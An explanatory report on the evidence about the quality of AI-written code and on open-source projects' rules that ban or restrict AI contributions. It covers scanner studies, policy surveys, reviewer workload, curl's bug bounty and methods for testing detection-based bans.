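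The tasks were chosen by how badly the older models did on them, without regard to how people did, which probably biases the comparison against AI. If Claude shares the older models' weaknesses, the gap would be smaller on ordinary tasks. Claude also wrote each function in one attempt, whereas a coding agent could run tests and a security scanner before submitting code.

### Warnings in real projects

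Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects, each marked as coming from one of five AI tools. They analysed the code before and after each commit and counted a warning as introduced by the commit if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

The researchers found 484,366 such warnings. Code smells made up 89.3% of them, likely errors 6.0% and security problems 4.7%. When two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand, about 86% were real problems. In one case, Copilot replaced a number in a test program with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program failed until a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

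Of the 464,900 warnings that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the project's latest version. The true figure may be a little higher, because warnings in deleted or completely rewritten files counted as resolved.

All of the nearly half a million warnings came from 9.1% of the commits. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), but they added about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed.

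The study has no human comparison group. Liu and colleagues explain that they couldn't build a reliable one because unmarked commits may contain AI code and marked ones may contain human edits. Without one, the totals can't justify judging code by its origin. For example, AI would have done better than humans on both measures if human commits in the same projects introduced warnings 15% of the time and 30% of those warnings survived, but worse on both if the human figures were 5% and 10%.

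An earlier, much-cited result described by Cotroneo and colleagues has the same problem. Researchers gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its programs. That is a good reason to check Copilot's code, but it doesn't show how people would have done on the same scenarios.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study comparing fixes by AI agents with fixes by people. The researchers will take problems that people fixed before 2021, restore each project to its state before the fix, and have agents solve the same problem. They will then estimate how the differences between the two fixes would add up over later releases. So far they have published only the design. The models may have seen some of the original fixes in training, which could make the agents' work look more like the human work than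 it would on a new problem.

### AI and human files from the same projects

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 19,816 files containing comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" with 36,467 human-written files from the same projects, in the same languages and of similar length where possible. When they checked samples by hand, 85% to 88% of the files they had classified as AI-generated were correctly classified.

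| Warnings per 1,000 lines | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 12.81 | 11.58 |
| Errors | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| Critical security warnings | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| High-severity security warnings | 0.934 | 0.464 |
| Medium-severity security warnings | 0.282 | 0.182 |

The AI files had about as many errors as the human files and slightly fewer critical security warnings, but twice as many high-severity ones. They repeated less code from elsewhere in the project. They contained fewer hard-coded passwords but more exposed access keys.

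The high-severity result depends heavily on the language. Per line, AI files had 3.5 times as many of these warnings as human files in JavaScript, a tenth as many in the closely related TypeScript, and about twice as many in C. The function-by-function comparison, however, had found more severe warnings in human C code. The result for a project's own language may therefore matter more than the overall average.

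The comparison includes only AI code that somebody labelled in a comment, and the "human" files may contain unlabelled AI code.

### Bugs and repairs that came later

Another approach is to trace bugs back to the changes that caused them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did this for pull requests in popular Python projects. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain a commit that later led to a bug.

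*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used a simpler method. For each of more than 60 million bug fixes by people, the researchers checked whether an agent had made the previous change to the same file. All three agents they studied had made that change less often than their share of the project's commits would predict. Projects also reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones.

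These results are evidence against the idea that agents generally cause more bugs, but the method could miss some bugs. It counts only fixes by people, so it excludes cases where developers ask an agent to repair an agent's mistake. It also links each bug to the previous change to the file, which may not have caused it.

Mao and colleagues found that developers changed 2.0% of the AI files again within 90 days, compared with 0.3% of the human files. But many of the human commits may have been bulk imports of finished code that nobody expected to edit, since they changed an average of 345 files each, compared with 93 for the AI commits.

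A randomized experiment avoids some of these problems. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Each participant in a second group then received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Whether the original developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the second developer took or to the quality of the resulting code.

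The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common, and used a single application. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) contrasts the experiment's result with another study's finding that AI adoption was linked to more rework and more review effort.

### How much the two groups overlap

Two groups can have different averages even though most of their members are alike. For many of their measures, Mao and colleagues report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, d would determine how much they overlap.

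| Measure, per function | AI average | Human average | Cohen's d | Approximate overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate paths through the code | 2.62 | 2.47 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Deepest level of nesting | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 93% |
| Share of tokens that are names or values | 36% | 24% | 0.66 | 74% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because measurements of real code don't follow bell curves. The widest gap is in a measure of style, which might help a detector but indicates little about quality. The number of paths through a function, a common measure of complexity, is almost useless for telling the groups apart.

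Mao and colleagues don't report d for security warnings, but their averages limit how many AI files can have a high-severity one. AI files average 257 lines, which works out to about 0.24 high-severity warnings per file. Even if no file had more than one, at least three-quarters of the AI files would have none.

The paired functions show what this overlap means for an origin rule. Suppose a project receives equal numbers of human and AI functions and refuses all the AI ones:

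| AI functions refused | Human functions with a warning | AI functions with a warning | Share of all functions with warnings that the rule stops | Refused functions with no such warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Java, any security warning | 3.0% | 8.2% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek, Java, any security warning | 3.0% | 19.6% | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen, C, any security warning | 8.9% | 6.7% | 43% | 93% |
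| Claude Opus 4.8, Python, severe warning | 1.5% | 7.5% | 83% | 93% |

In the last row, the rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.67, compared with about 0.55 when origin was used to predict whether a project would merge a pull request. Origin therefore predicts severe flaws in Python better than it predicts acceptance. But the rule rejects 185 functions without a severe warning and only 15 with one.

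### The user's skill and checking

An origin rule treats all AI users alike, so it matters how much the quality of the code depends on the user. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, a review of 24 studies, Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) name the prompt, the task description and the developer's expertise as key influences. Some of the studies found that AI improved quality, and others that it created new risks.

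Borg and colleagues found some sign that experience with AI helps. After a second developer had extended the code, it was slightly better if the original developer was a habitual AI user than if they were not. The effect was uncertain, and habitual users may have differed from the others in other ways.

Professional experience alone doesn't ensure secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related programming tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the harder tasks, but did much less to make it secure. Although the developers had been told that security would be assessed, only a few considered it when using Copilot, and many didn't realise that their code was insecure. Prompts that asked specifically about security sometimes led to safer code, but Copilot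 didn't catch every kind of mistake.

A review is therefore most useful when the reviewer knows what to look for. This fits the earlier experiment with the zoo program, in which people who knew Copilot had written the code fixed more of its bugs. But neither experiment had experts and beginners check the same AI code, so they don't show how much expertise improves a review.

### What the strongest evidence would justify

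The best argument that origin matters is that AI-written code has severe flaws more often and that different models make the same mistakes. One example is command injection, which lets an attacker run their own commands through a program. The scanner found 2,243 possible cases in the human Python functions, but 13,419 in GPT-3.5's, 10,908 in DeepSeek's and about 7,300 in Qwen's. On the benchmark's Python tasks, it found 26 in Claude Opus 4.8's code and eight in the human code. The weakness therefore appears in models from four companies and has lasted through several generations.

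On 62.8% of the 600 tasks, Claude's code had a type of warning that the older models' code had in common. The tasks explain some of this overlap, since more than half of the human versions also had defect warnings. But shared mistakes could be more dangerous than the same number of unrelated ones. If thousands of contributors use the same few models, an attacker who learns to exploit one common flaw could look for it in many projects.

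This evidence would justify extra security checks on AI-written code, aimed at flaws common in the project's language. In Python, a reviewer might start with command injection. In C, Claude's code had twice as many warnings as human code about race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of events. Knowing the code's origin is most useful for these checks when expert time is short. If a security specialist could read only half of the 400 Python functions in the Claude comparison, choosing the AI-written half would cover 15 of the 18 functions with severe warnings, while choosing at random would cover about nine.

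The case for refusing AI code is much weaker, because the researchers found these flaws with automatic scanners. A project can run the same scanners on every contribution. This would catch the 15 AI functions and three human functions with severe warnings, without rejecting the other 185 AI functions. Refusing AI code would make more sense if it also had many more flaws that scanners miss, but the studies that rely on scanners can't show whether it does.

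If a project wanted to refuse code because of its source, the evidence would better support a rule about particular models. DeepSeek's Java functions had security warnings three times as often as Qwen's. But the project would need to know which model wrote the code, and even an honest disclosure, such as the Linux kernel's label, may not include that.

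## What open-source projects' rules say and the reasons for them

Most open-source projects that have written rules about AI accept AI-assisted code, usually if a person understands it and takes responsibility for it. About 15% to 22% refuse or discourage it, depending on how researchers choose the projects and define a ban. Projects with bans most often cite review time and code quality, but many also have reasons that would apply even to flawless code.

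### How many projects refuse AI code

Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guides and AI policy files of 1,000 popular, active GitHub repositories and found 118 policies on AI. Of these, 51% welcome AI help, 27% permit it without encouraging it and 22% discourage it. They found no AI policy in the other 882 repositories, so repositories that discourage AI make up only 2.6% of the full sample.

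The later survey by Hora and colleagues covers 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of its 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 14.9% forbid it. The researchers see the rise from 78% in the earlier study to 83.3% as a sign that projects aren't becoming stricter. But the earlier study grouped projects that discourage AI with those that forbid it, and the later one didn't, so a project that only advises against AI could have changed groups without changing its rule.

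Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 projects' rules as they stood in February 2026. They found 37 of the projects by screening the 800 most-starred repositories and the other 30 by following links from those. Fourteen mainly try to keep AI content out, 40 admit it under special conditions, and 13 apply the same quality standards to all code. Yang and colleagues warn that a sample chosen this way can't show how common each approach is. Of the projects that admit AI content, 43% refuse some kinds of it outright, such as fully generated pull requests, so the number of bans depends on whether partial bans are counted.

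Robles and German combined the 118 policies with a community list of 106 and removed duplicates, leaving 209 projects. On the community list, 36% of projects prohibit AI. People compiled that list to follow the debate about AI rules, and it may have attracted projects with strong views.

| Where the policies came from | Policies | Share against AI code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 popular repositories | 118 | 22% discourage or forbid it |
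| 2,000 popular repositories and 36 well-known projects | 281 | 14.9% forbid it |
| 800 popular repositories, then links from their rules | 67 | 21% mainly try to keep it out |
| The 118 policies above and a community list | 209 | 20% prohibit it |

*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, found 72 formal policies among 86 or 87 major organisations (it gives both totals), including foundations that oversee many projects. Most of the policies permit AI help. Bans were at first mostly in low-level software such as operating systems, but have since spread to desktop programs and game engines.

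Researchers can also disagree about a single project's rules. Immich asks people not to open LLM-generated pull requests. Hora and Robbes classify this as discouragement in their survey, while Open Source Says No, a website that tracks bans, lists it as a ban. Robles and German quote Ghostty when explaining why projects prohibit AI, although Ghostty accepts AI-assisted code from people who disclose their use of AI and can explain the code.

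The rules also change quickly. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted to AI policy. Projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. Meilisearch, a search engine, asked contributors to disclose AI use when the researchers collected its rules, but by 11 November 2026 it was refusing all AI-generated content from outsiders. NetBox, a network management tool, replaced its prohibition with guidance for coding agents.

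### Where the bans draw the line

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, adopted its ban in April 2024. The operating system NetBSD has a similar rule, which presumes that LLM output is "tainted code" that nobody may add without written approval from the project's core team. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites both rules as published on the projects' sites on 1 October 2026.

In November 2026, Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans. The rules of Servo, a browser engine, and Zig, a programming language, had been checked for the list on 12 October. Contributions to Servo "must not include content generated by large language models or other probabilistic tools". Zig's rule for code is "No LLMs for patches / pull requests."

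Some bans are wider than others. The image library libvips refuses anything made "in whole or in part" with generative AI, while pdfcpu, a tool for PDF files, refuses work created "substantially" by AI. The expert's reworked draft of the page fix would break the libvips rule but might be acceptable to pdfcpu. The C library collection stb also refuses code that AI has only reviewed, which would rule out the page fix that the programmer typed by hand before asking a chatbot what could go wrong. No detector could enforce this part of the rule from the code, because the code contains no AI text.

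### Rules about understanding and volume

Many more projects set conditions on how contributors use AI than ban it. In Hora and colleagues' survey, 67.3% of policies require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the work. LLVM's rule, also in place in October 2026, makes contributors responsible for understanding and checking whatever a tool produced. FreeCAD, a design program, refuses raw AI output and expects contributors to justify their design decisions and answer reviewers' questions. It also advises against using AI at all, so a survey could reasonably class its rule as either permitting or discouraging AI.

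Projects are often stricter about communication than about code. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% forbid AI in communication and 13.9% permit it. NumPy and SciPy, two scientific libraries, accept disclosed AI code but not AI-written bug reports. Robles and German explain that tests can expose wrong code, whereas an invented bug looks real until somebody has spent time trying to reproduce it. DuckDB, a database, is the only one of their 209 projects that explicitly treats bug fixes and new features differently. Reviewers can check the result of a bug fix, such as the page fix, but a new feature also requires deciding what the project should become.

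Other projects limit how much anyone can submit, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Kilo Code, a coding tool, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once. Lamb (2026), a maintainer of Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that the project introduced a limit after people sent ten or more in a day. GitHub now lets projects cap the number of open pull requests from people without write access, or turn pull requests off (*What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, 2026).

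The browser project Ladybird goes further and accepts pull requests only from its own maintainers. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that the drawing tool tldraw and another project, Flue, automatically close pull requests from outsiders and send them to issues or discussions. These projects don't need to detect AI code from outsiders, but they also reject code that outsiders write by hand.

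### The reasons for bans

Robles and German recorded the reasons that 42 projects gave for prohibiting AI contributions. A project could give several. The last column considers whether each reason would still apply if the code had no defects:

| Reason | Projects | Does it apply to flawless code? |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | Yes, because someone must still check it |
| Code quality | 33 | No |
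| Copyright and licensing | 24 | Yes |
| Certifying the right to submit the code | 15 | Yes |
| Trust and community | 15 | Yes |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | Yes |
| Ethics | 8 | Yes |
| Security | 3 | No |

The copyright argument is that a model may reproduce code from its training data without the contributor knowing. If that code's licence conflicts with the project's, the project could be distributing it unlawfully. Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple computers, also worries that training data may include confidential or leaked Apple material. Many projects require contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Contributors know whether they copied code by hand, but they may have no way of knowing where a model's output came from. Projects that permit AI often hold the contributor responsible for any mistake, but this doesn't make the code's source easier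 to trace.

Ethical objections concern how companies build and run the models. The postmarketOS project, which develops an operating system for phones, objects to exploited labour, the use of people's work without consent or payment, and the energy and water that AI requires. Its developers don't want to support these harms even indirectly. These objections would remain even if AI-written code were better and took less work to review.

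Zig's main argument is that time spent reviewing a newcomer's first patch can help that person become a trusted contributor. If an LLM wrote the patch, the team says, the review "does nothing to help them add new, confident, trustworthy contributors". Reviewing even a correct patch could then be a poor use of the team's time. The argument is reasonable for a project that wants more maintainers, but it applies less clearly to an expert who uses AI and already understands the code.

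Some maintainers see review as a conversation and expect contributors to put in as much effort as they do. XScreenSaver's maintainer writes, "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it." SciActive, another project with a ban, argues that users trust maintainers to understand the code they distribute.

To a maintainer who doubts the contributor's motives, even harmless, correct work can seem worthless. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes three pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in comments. Claude had made the changes for someone with almost no GitHub activity since 2018 and no known connection to the project. Neil concluded that the contributor wanted credit on their profile and closed the requests without comment, but admits that this may have been unreasonable.

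### Whether the review load has grown

The most common reason for a ban, the burden on maintainers, depends partly on facts that researchers can measure. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, collected 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular GitHub projects between 2023 and 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, projected them into 2025, and compared the projection with what happened:

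| Contributors | Extra pull requests per week, all projects | Change in share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 520 (+6.8%) | −1.1% |
| More than one contribution to a project | 497 (+6.9%) | −3.5% |
| Only one contribution to a project | 25 (+5.8%) | −18.2% |

The increase is smaller than the study's title suggests. It averages fewer than two extra requests a week per project, on top of about 26. One project, the data-display program Kibana, received 181 more requests a week in 2025 than in 2024, equal to about a third of the total estimated excess.

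Projects merged about 41% of the requests from one-time contributors, down from about half, but these contributors sent only around 5% of the extra requests. The rest came from people who had contributed more than once, a group that includes both trusted regulars and anyone who sends 20 requests in an afternoon.

The merge figures don't fit together well. If the share fell by at least 3% in both groups and their proportions hardly changed, the overall share should have fallen by at least 3% too. The researchers fitted a separate model to each series, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact size. They also had no data on who used AI and no comparison group, and other changes in 2025 could have contributed.

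The number of requests may understate the work, because each one can contain more code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research projects on GitHub from early 2024 to mid-2026. The amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers continued to review about 80% of requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate fell below 30% for the contributors who submitted the most, although this group was defined by volume and not by AI use.

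AI-written code also seems to take somewhat more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarizes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This supports immich's complaint about back-and-forth, but this average difference wouldn't justify a ban on its own. The larger problem for most projects is probably the amount of code they receive.

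Lamb, who helps to run three data projects, writes that the number and size of pull requests have overwhelmed him over the past year. Many come from newcomers, with long descriptions of the code but little explanation of the problem it solves. When he comments, he often gets what seems to be an unedited AI reply within minutes. Long-standing contributors sometimes wait weeks for him, partly because of the new requests and partly, he admits, because he starts too many things at once.

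He also questions what such contributors add if they only pass his comments to a model, since he could do that himself and get the answer sooner. A real user of the software can bring knowledge of what needs fixing and a reason to keep working until it is fixed, both of which the model lacks.

### curl's bug bounty

The clearest case of overload involves security reports. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who found security flaws in it. Afroz and colleagues, drawing on press coverage of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, report that about one submission in six was once valid, but that this fell to one in 20 or 30 as AI-generated reports arrived. At one point, seven reports came in within 16 hours.

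Volunteers can't safely put off security reports, because any of them might describe a flaw that attackers can use. In January 2026, curl ended its six-year-old bug bounty programme. According to Yang and colleagues, the project said the payments tempted people to invent flaws, and the resulting reports overloaded the team.

curl didn't ban AI. It tells people to check a suspected problem and write the report themselves, and it bans anyone who submits an invented flaw. For code, its rules on quality and licensing are the same whether or not the contributor used AI. The figures come from before the bounty ended, so they can't show whether removing the reward improved the reports.

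The Linux kernel's maintainers moved AI-generated vulnerability reports off their private security list because so many were duplicates. A duplicate can be accurate and still waste time, so a rule that rejected only false reports wouldn't have helped.

### Whether a ban can work without a detector

Supporters of bans argue that a rule can be useful even if some breaches go undetected. Honest contributors will read it and not send AI code. When AI use is obvious or admitted, a maintainer can point to the rule and close the request without debating the code line by line. In doubtful cases, the maintainer can ask whether the contributor used AI, and lying would be a breach of trust as well as of the rule. Projects already depend on honesty when they ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code.

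This is a good argument for a project that wants less AI code for legal or ethical reasons, since even partial compliance helps. It is weaker for a project that wants better code, because the people most likely to obey may be the most careful. Suppose a project receives 300 AI-assisted contributions a year, 100 of them carefully checked and 200 unchecked. If a ban stops 80 of the checked contributions and 40 of the unchecked ones, 180 will still arrive. The project will have less to review, but the unchecked share of its AI-assisted contributions will have risen from 67% to 89%.

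The result could also go the other way, because people who send AI patches to dozens of projects for credit may avoid one that closes such patches immediately. Researchers haven't measured how many people comply with bans, or who does. Zig's experience suggests that compliance depends partly on the hosting site. When the project moved from GitHub to Codeberg, its team expected fewer violations because GitHub had been promoting AI tools to people as they filed reports.

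It is also useful for a project to have a quick reason to refuse a contribution, but this doesn't require a ban on AI. FastAPI, a library for building web services, encourages contributors to use AI tools but reserves the right to close low-effort requests and block the people who send them.

A ban wrongly excludes more people when maintainers require less evidence. If they act only on an admission or an agent's signature, they will rarely reject human-written work, but they will miss AI code without such traces. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The game engine Fyrox refuses any request its maintainers suspect of involving AI. Projects that act on suspicion will turn away some people who wrote their own code, even if the ban deters many AI users. The argument that a ban needs no detector therefore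 holds only if maintainers don't act on suspicion alone.

A ban also changes what people disclose. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study in which projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure afterwards, but its summary doesn't separate bans from rules that permit AI. Under a ban, disclosing AI use leads to rejection, as Miguel de Icaza found when he told the Godot project that he had used AI for his bug fix. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) describes disclosure as strategic communication, which suggests that contributors consider how others will react.

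Losing disclosure matters most to projects with copyright concerns. If a court later ruled against some kinds of AI output, a project with labels could find the affected code and replace it. A project with a ban would probably have less of that code but wouldn't know where it was. Some projects that accept AI also lose this record. The Python library Requests, for example, tells contributors to remove LLM co-author tags and take responsibility for every line.

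### What rules about conduct cost

Rules about conduct target the behaviour that maintainers complain about, whoever wrote the code. Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on cloud systems, introduced its policy after somebody opened 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. According to an article published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, Kyverno's team wanted contributors to understand their changes, disclose significant AI use and "own" what they submit. The article says the team didn't object to AI itself, which many maintainers use. Under such a rule, maintainers would accept the supervised agent's page fix and reject the hurried human version that adds one to every page count.

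The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether a contributor understands the work. Suppose a maintainer spends ten minutes on each of 100 contributions, asking a question and reading the answer, and a full review takes an hour. The questions take 1,000 minutes, so they save time only if they stop at least 17 contributions from reaching full review. That is easy if half the contributors can't answer, but much harder if contributors can get a convincing reply by pasting the question into a chatbot.

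Maintainers seem to prefer checks that take them little effort. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of 11 measures, none of them a complete ban on AI. Stricter automatic tests had the most support, at 73%, followed by closing requests with obvious warning signs, such as a drastic rewrite, at 71%. Two-thirds would check that contributors understand their work, and 63% would require disclosure. Only 34% would have more people share the work of sorting requests, which needs volunteers that many projects don't have.

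Judging contributors by their history takes even less effort. Lamb plans to give priority to users of the software, previous contributors, and people with GitHub accounts more than a year old and a reasonable record elsewhere. He will also favour requests that other contributors have already approved. He doesn't need to identify AI code to do this, but he recognises that newcomers will find it hard to build a record if nobody reviews their work. Zig's team made nearly the opposite choice and refused AI code so that it could keep investing in newcomers.

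Limits based on history affect many people but relatively little code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a 2016 study in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. A project could therefore ignore casual contributors for a while and lose little code. Afroz and colleagues warn that the harm comes later, when existing maintainers leave and nobody has learned enough to replace them. A cap of three open requests is gentler, since a newcomer with one patch would never reach it, but it wouldn't stop 50 people from each submitting one poor patch.

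## How a detection-based rule could be tested

A project could test a detection-based rule in three ways before using it to refuse contributions. It could measure how often the detector is wrong on contributions of known origin, check whether the detector's scores help predict bad code, and compare projects that adopt the rule with similar ones that don't. Researchers have run parts of these tests, but it seems no one has published a full version of any of them for a ban on AI-written code.

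### Accuracy on contributions with a recorded history

A group of projects could recruit volunteers, log everything they do in their editors, and randomly assign each one to make a small change by hand, with autocomplete or with a current coding agent. Without random assignment, the detector might score well just by recognising the kinds of task that people give to agents. Some agent users would rework the result, some would submit it unread, and a few would try to disguise it. The projects would need to decide in advance which of these methods break the rule, because flagging an agent's draft that an expert had reworked could count as a success or a mistake.

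The volunteers should include newcomers and people whose first language isn't English, and the test should report error rates separately for each group. Newcomers have no record in the project to weigh against a false flag, and Robles and German found that only 17 of their 209 projects (8%) explicitly distinguish between new and regular contributors. Comments are one of a detector's main clues, so it may make different mistakes with people who write English as a second language. Existing benchmarks can't settle this. *AICD Bench*, for example, kept only samples whose documentation was almost certainly in English. It also dropped samples shorter than six lines, which would exclude the one-line page fix.

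Even a test with no false positives leaves some doubt about the false-positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent human contributions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A detector that flags none of 300 human contributions could therefore have a false-positive rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With one mistake in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Each group of contributors needs its own sample of 300 people, because a good result for regular contributors doesn't establish the rate for newcomers.

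Several patches by the same person don't count as independent, because a detector that mistakes someone's style for AI will probably do so again. Suppose 30 people each write ten patches and the detector flags none of them. If it always treats one person's patches alike, the 300 patches provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper limit is about 10%. More generally, with *m* patches per person and a correlation of *r* between the results for one person's patches, *n* patches are worth about

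*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0.3, the 300 patches are worth about 81, and the limit is 3.7%. A test without any false positives provides no way to estimate *r*, so it is safer to use one patch per person.

The result would support the rule if the upper limit were acceptable for every group and the detector caught most of the code the rule forbids. It would undermine the rule if the detector did well on average but flagged 5% of newcomers' own work, or if it missed most reworked drafts in a project that bans them. Few projects could run this test on their own, but a company with detailed editor logs, such as Google, could run much of it on code it already has.

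### Whether origin adds to what the project already knows

A project that uses origin as a proxy for quality can also check whether a change builds and passes its tests, how large it is, whether it links to an issue, and how the author's earlier work turned out. The second test measures how much a detector's score adds to this evidence.

The project would fit a statistical model to older pull requests, using the ordinary evidence to predict which ones maintainers rejected or later reverted. It would then add the origin score, refit the model, and compare the two versions on newer requests. Suppose 200 of 1,000 newer requests were rejected or reverted, and maintainers have time to examine 200 closely. If the first model puts 100 of the bad requests among its 200 riskiest and the second puts 102 there, the origin score adds too little to justify using it. If the second puts 130 there, and the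 gain holds up in later months, the score is worth using.

The models should use only information available before a maintainer starts reading. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model whose AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.77 when features that change after a request opens were removed.

Rejections are also a risky measure of quality. If maintainers reject code because they suspect AI wrote it, an origin score will predict rejection even when the code is good. Reverts avoid some of this problem but exist only for merged changes. Using both measures and leaving out rejections based on origin would help.

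Reviewers could also judge the contributions from the first test without knowing how the volunteers had made them. Adding each contribution's true origin to the model would then show how much a perfect detector could improve its predictions. If the true origin didn't improve them, a better detector wouldn't help.

Pansuriya and colleagues came close to running this test. They predicted whether projects would accept human and agent requests, using features such as the length of the description and the size of the change. Their best model had an F1 of 0.958, but predicting that every request would be accepted scored 0.957, because projects had merged 91.8% of them. The model's AUROC of 0.676 better reflects its modest ability to rank requests. They conclude that authorship alone shouldn't mark a request as risky, but they don't report whether adding origin improved the predictions.

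Yoshioka and colleagues modelled human and agent requests separately, so they couldn't measure what origin itself contributed. They found that each extra reviewer comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7% for human requests and lowered them by 2.8% for agent ones. A fair test should therefore let origin change the weight of other features as well as add to the risk directly.

The comparison needs to include the contributor's record, which may already provide much of the useful information. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that the submitter's past success rate was strongly associated with acceptance, with an odds ratio of about 10. A detector that merely picked out people with poor records would look useful if the comparison left those records out.

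### What happens after a project adopts the rule

A detector could pass both tests and the rule could still do harm, for example by driving away careful contributors. The third test compares the change in projects that adopt the rule with the change in similar projects that don't, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average monthly hours of review are:

| | Before | After | Change |
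|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt the rule | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Similar projects without it | 40 | 50 | +10 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the rule added two hours of work. Compared with similar projects, it saved eight.

The projects should also measure what reviewers no longer have time to do. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found that after GitHub Copilot was introduced, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. The projects should count defects per merged change, because a project that merges less code will tend to have fewer defects in total. It would also be useful to count how many newcomers contribute again within a year.

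Disclosure is harder to interpret. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* collects arguments about the AI policy of GCC, a collection of compilers. One commenter argued that unenforceable rules which punish honesty lead to dishonesty, while another thought that people who lie about their code eventually slip up. A fall in disclosed AI use after a ban would fit either view, since people might be using less AI or hiding it. An anonymous survey of contributors could help to separate these two explanations.

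The results would support a rule meant to protect quality and reviewers' time if review hours fell, defects per change didn't rise and as many newcomers stayed. They would count against it if review hours didn't fall, or fell mainly because the project lost good contributors. A project that objects to AI code on legal or ethical grounds would instead want to know how much of it still got in.

Several other influences could distort the comparison:

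- **Timing.** A project may adopt a rule after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway.
- **Wider trends.** Afroz and colleagues found that one-time contributors' merge rate fell by 18% in 2025 relative to the projected trend. Disclosure has changed too: in the commits studied in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, explicit credit to AI rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025.
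- **Agent use.** *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026) summarizes a study of 11,097 projects in which newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points after projects adopted agents. Projects that ban AI may differ from others in how much their regular developers were already using agents.
- **Other changes.** A project may introduce a limit on open requests or stricter tests at the same time as a ban.
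- **Displacement.** People whom one project turns away may send their code to the comparison projects, which would make the ban look more effective than it is.

curl's experience shows how hard it can be to separate these influences. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk given in October, Stenberg describes the reports that arrived after the bug bounty ended as numerous but generally of high quality, with little slop. Ending the payments may have discouraged people from inventing flaws, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real ones.

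Researchers can check for false effects by pretending that the change happened earlier than it did. Afroz and colleagues used January 2024 as the pretend date and found no effect on pull requests. They did find significant "effects" on issues, so their later results for issues are less reliable.

A foundation that oversees many projects could randomly choose which ones adopt the rule first. This would remove most of the bias that arises when projects decide for themselves whether to adopt it. Experiments on this scale are feasible, since Pansuriya and colleagues describe a randomized trial at Microsoft that tested reminders about overdue pull requests in 147 code repositories.

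The closest published test of a detection-based ban is *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), which studied Stack Exchange communities after ChatGPT's release. Eighteen of them banned AI-generated answers by April 2023, and moderators enforced the bans with detectors and their own judgement. The researchers matched 15 of the 18 with 85 similar communities that had no ban.

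After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 13%, and the number of answers per question didn't change significantly. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%. These effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology. The technical communities, which are more like software projects, showed no significant effect on any of the three measures.

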